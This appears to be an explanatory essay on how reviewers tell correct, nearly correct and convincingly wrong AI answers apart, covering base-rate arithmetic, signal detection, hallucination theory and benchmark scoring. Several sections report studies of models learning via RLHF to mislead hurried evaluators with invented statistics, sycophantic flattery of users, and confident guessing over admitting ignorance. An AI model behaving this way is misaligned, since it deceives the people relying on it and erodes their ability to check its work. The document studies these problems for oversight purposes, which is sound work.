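# Telling correct, nearly correct and convincingly wrong AI answers apart, and why checking them costs so much

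## Three kinds of answer and the task of the person checking them

Generative AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Much of what they produce is right, some is slightly wrong, and some is false in a way that most readers would not notice, but all of it is written in much the same fluent prose. The reviewer is the person who has to decide whether to accept an answer, correct it or reject it, whatever their job title. A few reviewers will hold the role formally, because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight of high-risk systems. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes these overseers' task as detecting errors and discriminatory outputs. Most people become reviewers by accident. *AI Debt* (2026) lists judges, teachers, managers and clients among those who end up checking text that someone else generated and did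 not verify properly.

These products run on large language models, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Training starts from ordinary text. Given a passage, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. To produce a reply, the model computes these probabilities for the first token, a program picks a token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the reply ends. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) started from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 "pretrained solely to predict the next token". Developers now add further training, for example on human ratings of replies and on problems whose answers a program can check, and many current systems work through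 a problem in writing or call a calculator before they reply. These changes have made them far more accurate. They still build text from likely continuations, though, and a likely continuation isn't necessarily likely to be true. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, a paper on medical diagnosis, has the subtitle "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". Pre-test probability is a doctor's estimate, before any test, of how likely a patient is to have a disease. John D. Cook, in the blog post *Automation and Validation*, calls AI results "plausible by construction, though not always correct".

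### The definitions

A correct answer has claims, reasoning and sources that all hold for the way it is used. A nearly correct answer is mostly right but contains an error or omission that matters for at least some uses. A convincingly wrong answer has a false main conclusion that a typical reader would accept. Answers that are wrong and look wrong form a fourth group, which is less of a problem for reviewers. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) likewise reports that users easily catch obvious inventions but miss the errors in mostly correct summaries and confidently wrong answers.

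The last of the three terms adapts one from Lightman and colleagues, who wrote of "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. They were training a reward model, which grades each step of a solution to a mathematics problem, and they needed people to label steps as good or bad. Labels on solutions with obvious mistakes did little to improve the grader, so they picked solutions that their best current grader rated highly but that ended in the wrong result. "Convincing" therefore meant convincing to the grader, whereas the definition above refers to a human reader, and "wrong" referred only to the final answer. Lightman and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in checking only the final answer, which is that a solution can reach the right result by bad reasoning and still pass. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which the final answer is correct but the steps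 leading to it are "completely flawed". Someone who reuses those steps on the next problem will get it wrong, which is a good reason to include reasoning in the definition of a correct answer.

The three kinds of answer are regions of a scale rather than natural classes, because whether an error matters depends on how the answer is used. Cook gives the example of a shopping recommender, where an occasional bad suggestion loses a few sales, and aircraft collision avoidance, where an occasional error could be catastrophic. For work that one person delivers to another, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable criterion. One of its conditions for a serious error is that the recipient would act wrongly on it, or that the organisation would suffer harm or embarrassment.

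Even this assumes that someone can say what the right answer is. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that language-model text is often partly right, so a reader may rely on one claim and discard the next, and that there is no clear benchmark of correctness for career or relationship advice. The definitions work best for questions with a standard that the reviewer could in principle consult.

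### A disease test

A disease affects 1% of people. A test detects 90% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 9% of those who do not. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease?

*What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011) uses the same numbers in a question about mammography and solves it by counting people. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 9% test positive, which is 89.1 on average. The correct answer is the share of positives who are ill, which is 9/(9 + 89.1), or 9.2%.

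Suppose a model applies the 9% to all 1,000 people, although only healthy people can be false positives. This gives 90 false positives and an answer of 9/99, or 9.1%. The result is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and nobody would treat a patient differently because of it. The same mistake can matter more in a clinic where 30% of patients have the disease. Of every 1,000 patients there, 270 of the 300 who are ill test positive, along with 63 of the 700 who are healthy, so the true figure is 270/333, or 81%. The faulty method gives 270/360, or 75%. That is close enough for a doctor who only wants to know whether illness is more likely than not. But a doctor who starts treatment above 80% would wrongly withhold it, so for that doctor the same reasoning has produced a convincingly wrong answer instead of a nearly correct one.

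A third reply to the original question is "90%, since the test detects 90% of cases". The reason is true, and the number comes from the question. But the question was about the share of people with a positive test who are ill, and 90% is the share of ill people who test positive.

| How the reply reasons | 1% of people ill | 30% ill | 47% ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes false positives from healthy people only | 9.2% | 81% | 90% |
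| Takes false positives from everyone | 9.1% | 75% | 82% |
| Repeats the share of cases the test detects | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the right-hand column, where 47% of people are ill, the worst of the three methods happens to produce the right number, so judging a method by its result can mislead.

The 90% reply convinces people, including doctors. When Gigerenzer asked 160 gynaecologists the mammography version, 60% put the chance at 80% to 90%, and another 19% put it at 1%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) attributes the high estimates to physicians mistaking the test's sensitivity, the share of cases it detects, for the chance of disease after a positive result. The Association for Psychological Science's *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care* recounts an informal study that David Eddy published in 1982, using slightly different figures. About 95 of 100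 American physicians answered around 75%, when the correct answer was 7.7%. The article also reports that a one-hour lecture on counting people raised the share of gynaecologists who understood the answer from 21% to 87%, though the lecture covered this exact problem. A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, cited in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, found that 76% of participants, including medical professionals, still failed to calculate this kind of probability.

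According to *CogBias* (2026), Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found in 2024 that GPT-4 neglected base rates (here, the 1%) about as often as people do, but a current model would very probably answer 9.2% to the question above. In trials that Peh and colleagues ran in October 2026, a current commercial model got a multi-step calculation right five times out of five. The question above is a useful example because a reader can see all of it at once, but the errors that reach reviewers today tend to be in longer answers, on subjects where the reader cannot redo the work in a minute.

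### Accepting and rejecting

An answer is either good enough to act on for a given use or not, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it. A nearly correct answer counts as right if its error is harmless for that use, and as wrong otherwise. Correcting an answer counts as rejecting the original.

| | The answer is right for this use | The answer is wrong for this use |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer accepts it** | Sound acceptance | Overreliance |
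| **The reviewer rejects it** | False alarm | Detection |

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer identifies as wrong. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, so a reviewer who detects 70% of wrong answers over-relies on the other 30%. A false alarm is a right answer that the reviewer marks as wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers marked this way. Neither rate depends on the error rate, which is the share of answers that are wrong before anyone checks them.

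A reviewer is a test for errors, so the arithmetic of the disease test applies. If 1% of 1,000 answers are wrong, a reviewer who detects 90% of the wrong answers and wrongly rejects 9% of the right ones will reject about 98 answers, 9 of them wrong and 89 right.

The detection rate means little by itself, since anyone can reach 100% by rejecting everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in the reviewer's role, includes a striking pair of figures: a detection rate of 99% beside a false-alarm rate of 58%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well an observer can tell two things apart from how ready the observer is to say yes, handles such cases. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI, and Peh and colleagues to candidates who check an AI's draft. Its measure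 of discrimination is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Zero means that the reviewer cannot tell right from wrong at all. The 99% and 58% give 2.33 − 0.20, or about 2.1. The reviewer with 90% and 9% gets 1.28 + 1.34, or about 2.6. The second reviewer misses ten times as many errors and is nevertheless the better judge of which answers are wrong. A test that rewards detections alone, as Peh and colleagues put it, rewards suspicion.

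How suspicious a reviewer should be depends on how often answers are wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is. The standard result, set out by Peh and colleagues, is that the reviewer should reject an answer when the signs of trouble in it are sufficiently more likely to appear in a wrong answer than in a right one. The threshold is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, multiplied by the ratio of the stakes in judging a right answer to the stakes in judging a wrong one. If 10% of answers are wrong and the stakes are equal, the signs must be nine times as likely in a wrong answer. If the error rate is the same but a wrong answer carries nine times the stakes, the reviewer should reject whenever the signs are at all more likely in a wrong answer.

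Accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one often do unequal harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) considers community health workers in India who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, so the patient still gets the usual standard of care. If she accepts a wrong answer, she may give the wrong dose. Overreliance, the acceptance of wrong advice, is therefore the worse failure in her job, but not in every setting. In-Mind cites a 2024 medical imaging study that, according to its title, found that underreliance, the rejection of correct advice, harmed the collaboration more than overreliance did. The harm from rejecting an answer depends on what replaces it, and In-Mind notes that human oversight sometimes introduces errors into accurate outputs.

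Research papers use these labels differently. *Beyond Accuracy* counts rejecting a wrong answer as a hit, while *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. Definitions of overreliance also vary. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the broad definition given above, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice. Another ten recorded people's decisions before they saw the advice, which lets researchers distinguish people who abandoned a right decision because of the AI from those who were already wrong and stayed wrong. The remaining two examined whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the final decision. The broad definition suits reviewers at work, who seldom write down their own answer first, but it does not separate the model's influence from the reviewer's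 own ignorance.

### Two questions

A reviewer may not be able to tell which kind of answer they are checking. In-Mind imagines a hospital system that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, overseen by doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. The doctors would help if they could pick out the system's mistakes, but it is not obvious how they could do so when the system is better at diagnosis than they are. Cook similarly says that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable, provided someone has a way to find the other 10%.

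The verification burden is the time, mental effort and motivation a person spends establishing whether a model's output is usable, and it varies enormously between tasks. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), a blog post, separates tasks by comparing the effort of checking with the effort of doing the work. Running a piece of code or clicking a link to see whether the page exists takes much less effort than writing the code or searching for the page. But checking a translation properly more or less requires translating the passage. Pulling one figure out of each of a million badly formatted PDFs is similar. No single file is hard to check, but confirming each figure means opening the file, finding the table and reading the number, which is the whole job again. The disease test is also like the translation, because a reviewer who does not already know the answer has to count out the 1,000 people.

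## Why wrong answers can look as good as right ones

A reviewer who cannot redo the work has to judge an answer by other signs, and the easiest to see is how well it reads. In human writing, good prose is some evidence of accuracy, because people who write carefully have often been careful with the facts too. Several stages of a language model's training weaken that link.

### Learning grammar and learning birthdays

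*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

Almost every sentence in the training text is an example of grammar, so a model has a great many chances to learn it. A private person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary, and no rule connects the name to the date. The later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), makes the same distinction between one-off details, which lead to unavoidable errors, and recurring regularities such as grammar, which do not.

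To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with judging. Any language model can serve as a judge of statements if it accepts each statement to which it assigns a probability above some threshold. Give this judge a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and count how often it misjudges. For a model that has so far only learned to predict text, the share of errors in its own output then satisfies

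error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration and is normally small at this stage. For a birthday the middle term is tiny, since there are 364 wrong dates. If the judge does no better than a coin toss on birthdays, its misjudgement rate is one half, and the bound comes out close to 1, so nearly every birthday the model produces will be wrong. On spelling, where the judge is reliable, the bound drops to about zero and gives no reason to expect mistakes.

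To estimate how many facts are as hopeless as the obituary birthday, the paper uses a method from Alan Turing. In this method, the share of observations that appear exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It can state a made-up birthday in the same well-formed sentence as Einstein's, which the training text repeats many times.

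Some errors have other causes. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, partly because it receives the word in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. A better model fixes this kind of mistake, but reasoning can't recover a date that was never in the training text. In that case, a model can look the date up or decline to answer.

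The theory makes coarser distinctions than a reviewer would like. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines truth only by the source documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 version does separate valid statements from errors, but it treats an answer with one small falsehood as just as erroneous as one that is wrong throughout. It therefore explains why errors appear in good prose, but does not predict how many of them will be nearly correct answers and how many will be convincingly wrong ones.

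### Tests that reward a guess

A finished product can still avoid guessing. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it used only a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that models still guess after later training because of the way developers score them.

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, is worthwhile. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair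 answer that contains a hallucination.

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, and 90% means a penalty of 9. At 75% the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2, a slip that its own formula exposes.)

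OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns below show OpenAI's figures with the penalties applied.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

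On the usual scoring o4-mini wins by two points. For a reviewer it is far worse, because it hands over 75 wrong answers where the other model hands over 26. When o4-mini did answer, it was right 24% of the time, against 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Even the more cautious model guessed too much for a penalty of 1, under which a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten both. (Neither model knew of any penalty, so the comparison is a little unfair to them.)

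The arithmetic proves that the incentive to guess exists, but comparing two models that differ in many other ways cannot show how much of the guessing in current products comes from it. Web search helps with obscure facts, but Kalai and colleagues point out that a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing.

### Training on approval

Developers also train models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. If raters overlook a certain kind of error, the reward model probably won't lower an answer's score for it either. If raters prefer confident arguments, training makes the language model's arguments more confident,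 whether or not the conclusions are right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two small models, Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B. Evaluators judged output from before and after RLHF without being told which was which. In the reading task, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, saw a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, two possible answers, and the model's argument for the answer it chose. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

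The team tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' replies. For programming, they used a stand-in for human raters, which approved any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
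|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models were hardly more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. For programs, their detection rate fell from about 70% to 52%, even though they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests.

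The evaluators' comments suggest why they accepted wrong answers. Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent and included invented statistics and quotations that looked authoritative. The trained model's wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. They also had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, which made the fault harder to find by reading the code. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3%. Yet the earlier model's program was the one that failed an evaluator's first test.

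Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and disputed what the experiment shows in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The language model received a passage cut so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. Training under these conditions could teach the model only to persuade, not to be right. When they switched to a newer model, let it reason in writing and restored the full passages, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell.

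This objection is serious but partial. Chandna and colleagues reran only the general-reward version of the reading task and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut off at the end, but they did not rerun the training. Wen's team replied that they limited the information intentionally, since real raters do not have time to read long sources. That is reasonable, but it narrows the finding to training on approval from people who do not consult the source. Nobody disputes what the evaluators did, so the study is still decent evidence that capable people in a hurry accept well-argued wrong answers, but it does not reliably show how often ordinary training produces such answers.

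Research on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, better supports the general worry. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that human raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimising for such preferences sometimes produced agreement at the expense of truth. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions linking a bias in the preference data to a later change in the model's behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions that it replied "That's incredibly powerful" to a user who said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet".

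Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they attribute what has happened in products to feedback from users, not paid annotators. The distinction matters because a developer can give annotators the source and enough time to read it, whereas a user who clicks thumbs-up has usually checked nothing. Sycophantic errors are also awkward for users to review, because they have to doubt something they already believe.

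### The visible errors go first

As models improve, their remaining errors may be of a different kind. Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, built a program that searches the web for passages that machine translation systems translate badly. They then used an automatic labeller to sort the errors made on the same English–Ukrainian test by two Google models, Gemma-3-27b (a fairly small open model) and Gemini-2.5-Pro (a frontier model in 2025).

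| Share of each model's errors | Fluency and style | Terminology | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b | 14.2% | 48.2% | 37.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 8.7% | 37.6% | 53.7% |

Someone reading a Ukrainian translation without the English original can spot an awkward phrase or a grammatical mistake, and a specialist might notice a wrong technical term. But an accuracy error, such as a mistranslation or a missing clause, can leave a well-written Ukrainian sentence with a different meaning, and finding it requires the original.

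These are shares of each model's errors, not error rates, so they don't show that Gemini-2.5-Pro mistranslates more. Xu and colleagues describe it as more prone to errors that change the meaning, but that depends on how many errors each model made in total. If Gemini made 70% as many errors as Gemma, the two would have made the same number of accuracy errors, and below 70% Gemini would have made fewer.

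Whatever the totals, Gemma made 2.6 accuracy errors for every error of fluency or style, and Gemini made 6.2. A reader who treats clumsy wording as a sign of deeper errors therefore gets far fewer warnings per accuracy error from Gemini, the stronger model. These figures come from automatic labels on difficult texts in one language pair, so the exact ratios may not apply to other work. Wen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in programming, where the trained model made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

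### Why smooth text seems true

Good prose can mislead readers because it affects how they judge the content. Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy it feels to take something in. Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer reviewed the research in 2009 and concluded that people judge a statement more likely to be true when it is easy to process, whatever makes it easy. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background, and people were somewhat more inclined to believe the easily read ones. Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh found that a saying such as "woes unite foes" seemed more accurate than a version in which a synonym broke the rhyme.

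These experiments used single sentences and predate chatbots by two decades, so applying them to a page of AI output takes some extrapolation. The effects are also averages across many people, and a reader with a reason to check can override them. But a language model makes nearly everything easy to read, including what it has made up, so the feeling of ease no longer helps readers tell true claims from false ones. A wrong answer can even be easier to follow than the right one. In the disease test, "90%, since the test detects 90% of cases" can be absorbed in a moment, while the correct 9.2% requires the reader to keep track of 1,000 imaginary people.

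### Training for answers that are easy to check

If training can make answers more persuasive, it should also be able to make them easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to reach correct final answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution judged these less accurately, and more slowly, than solutions from before the training. The solutions became confusing without any human rater rewarding confusion, because the training gave no reward for clarity.

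The alternative adds a much smaller model, the verifier, and trains the two in alternating phases:

1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. The large model, called the prover, receives one of two roles at random. As a "helpful" prover it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and as a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
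3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes the latest sneaky solutions, and the cycle repeats.

Ideally, the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier always accepts them (completeness), and the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a comparable prover could devise (soundness). In practice, both hold only roughly, and the results depend on the verifier's size. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round.

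Over successive rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, although only the small verifier had influenced the training. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as the untrained model's and much more often right. They were still less often right than those of the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the legible model and 80% for the one trained only for correctness. The method also requires problems with known answers. The sneaky prover improved too, and contractors became worse at judging its solutions as training went on, though those figures come from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws.

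Kim and Lee try to avoid this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. The solver is trained only to answer correctly. The translator then rewrites the solver's solution into a form that a verifier can check, and must keep the same final answer. On grade-school problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a single prover trained in roughly Kirchner's way scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee suggest that this prover may have done worse partly because it could not reason before writing its proof, so the gap probably overstates the benefit of dividing the work. The solver and translator were also versions of an older model, Llama 2, from 2023.

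The translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but 43% still ended in a wrong answer because the translator preserves the solver's mistakes. The training penalised the translator for making the wrong solutions convincing to the verifier. Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people, so we don't know whether human checkers would catch the wrong ones more easily.

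## How model errors differ from those of human experts

Most reviewers learned to check work by checking other people's, and Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that this experience carries over poorly to language models. They write that human errors tend to come at the edges of a person's knowledge and to cluster, so someone who makes one calculus mistake will probably make more. People also make more mistakes when they are tired, and those who are weak at calculus will often say "I don't know". By contrast, Schneier and Sanders describe a model's errors as seemingly random in timing, evenly spread across topics, and stated as confidently as its true statements. A small change in the wording of a prompt can produce a completely different answer.

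The article is an essay that offers examples rather than measurements. Later data support its claims about inconsistency and partly support its claims about confidence. They give the least support to its claim that errors occur at random.

### Which tasks the errors fall on

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and text editing. They graded each question by how hard people would expect it to be. The models were generally right less often on harder questions, which is some evidence against an even spread of errors. But there was no level of difficulty at which they could be relied on to be right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. A model that could add numbers of 50 digits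 or more might still fail at "Add 3913 and 92".

Current models fail much less often. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for easy questions that these models still get wrong. One asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The team kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants by renaming things, reordering clauses or altering the picture, and again kept only those that some model had got wrong. Four people tried each original question with pen and paper, without calculators, web search or AI, and the team dropped it unless at least three answered it correctly. After a further audit, 136 families of four questions remained, or 544 prompts. Eighteen models then answered every prompt six times, also without tools.

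The human raters and the models had different weaknesses. The raters did worst on mathematical and symbolic questions (76% right) and best on questions about images (84%), while the models scored 98% on the first group and 83% on the second. Across 19 subcategories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People were weakest at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the models' weakest areas, though people found both easy.

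The human figures cover all 315 candidate questions, but the model figures cover only the 136 that remained after selection, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Choosing questions that models fail may also have produced part of the negative correlation. A symbolic question that a leading model still gets wrong is likely to be intricate, and so hard for a person to work out by hand, whereas a picture question that a model gets wrong can be trivial for a person. The result does not contradict Zhou and colleagues, who compared easy and hard questions of the same kind. A longer sum can be harder for both people and models even if models generally do better on sums than on pictures.

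### Whether the answer stays the same

A standard benchmark score is the share of single answers that are right. Kelly and colleagues also calculated what happens over four answers. If c of the six answers to a prompt were right, the chance that at least one of four answers picked from the six is right is

1 − C(6 − c, 4)/C(6, 4),

and the chance that all four are right is

C(c, 4)/C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and equals zero when b is larger than a. Suppose a model got a prompt right five times out of six. Its ordinary score is 83%. The chance of at least one right answer in four is 100%, and the chance of four right answers is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the second figure across the four prompts in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

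| | One answer right | At least one of four right | All four right | All 16 in the family right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but on average they got all 16 answers right in only 85.8% of families. Much of that drop occurs because small risks of error add up over 16 answers. If every answer carried the same independent risk of error, about 3%, only 60% of families would have 16 right answers. The actual figure is much higher because the errors are concentrated in a few prompts.

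This makes repetition a poor check on the best model's answers. Four answers from GPT-6.2 Astra to the same prompt were all wrong about 2.1% of the time and a mixture of right and wrong only 0.4% of the time. Someone who got a wrong answer and asked again would usually get another wrong answer, though not necessarily the same one. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the four answers were mixed 31% of the time, so asking again would reveal far more. *Beyond Accuracy* describes a cruder inconsistency, in which several of twelve models did a medical assessment task flawlessly on one run and failed outright on another.

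Whether people are more consistent is unknown, because each rater answered each question only once. Raters got 90.8% of the final questions right, less than the leading models, even though the team had kept only questions that most raters answered correctly. If errors were independent, a person with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right about 21% of the time. The models' 85.8% is disappointing for software that solves research mathematics, but probably not by the standard of a person without a calculator. Schneier and Sanders themselves note that the wording of a question can drastically change people's answers in opinion polls.

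### Signs of doubt

Zhou and colleagues counted evasive answers separately from wrong ones. Between the early GPT-3 models and GPT-4, evasive answers almost disappeared, and wrong answers replaced many of them. The models also didn't evade much more often as questions became harder, as a cautious person would.

Humanity's First Exam used an AI judge to look for doubt in models' answers to prompts they had failed. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of these cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues did not label the right answers in the same way, so it is unclear whether any of these models hedge more when they are wrong. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* reports that GPT-5 was barely better than chance at predicting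 which tasks it would fail.

A model's internal probabilities can be more informative than its prose. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained small models to predict the prestige of the journal that had published a given research idea. The models gave higher probabilities to their right answers than to their wrong ones. A reviewer reading a chatbot's reply normally doesn't see these probabilities.

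People do not always admit ignorance either. Three of the four raters named a real treaty in answer to an exam question about an event that never happened. Most of the gynaecologists in Gigerenzer's study badly overestimated the chance of cancer, even though the question came from their own field.

### Where errors cluster

Model errors cluster by topic. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high lifted its score for 16 right answers from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic families, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. In medicine, *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect accuracy overall. The remaining errors were concentrated in probability calculations like the disease test and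 in areas where the science is changing.

Among closely related questions, though, the errors look much more like those Schneier and Sanders describe. For the top 12 models, failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing another in the same family. In most families where a model failed at all, it failed on only one prompt and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, which drew 78 wrong answers out of 108, compared with 11 out of 324 for the other three prompts combined. These errors were far from random, since so many models shared them, but a reviewer who had seen a model handle the other three prompts would have had no reason to expect it to fail the fourth.

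Models' errors can also resemble people's. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to puzzles that require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, they had a language model edit a program for the correct rule, and kept the edited program only if it reproduced that answer. They found such programs for about half the errors of both people and reasoning models. Both groups tended to adopt rules that were too simple, that fitted only some of the examples, or that depended on the wrong feature. On one set of puzzles, the programs matching people's wrong answers were 19% shorter than the correct ones, while the same editing procedure shortened programs by only 5% when it started from right answers.

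This is good evidence that AI errors are weird only up to a point. But the method finds only wrong rules that resemble the right one, so any bizarre errors would be in the half of errors it could not reproduce. People and models can also make the same kind of mistake on different puzzles, and a reviewer needs to know where the mistakes will be as well as what they look like.

### Doctors and models writing the same document

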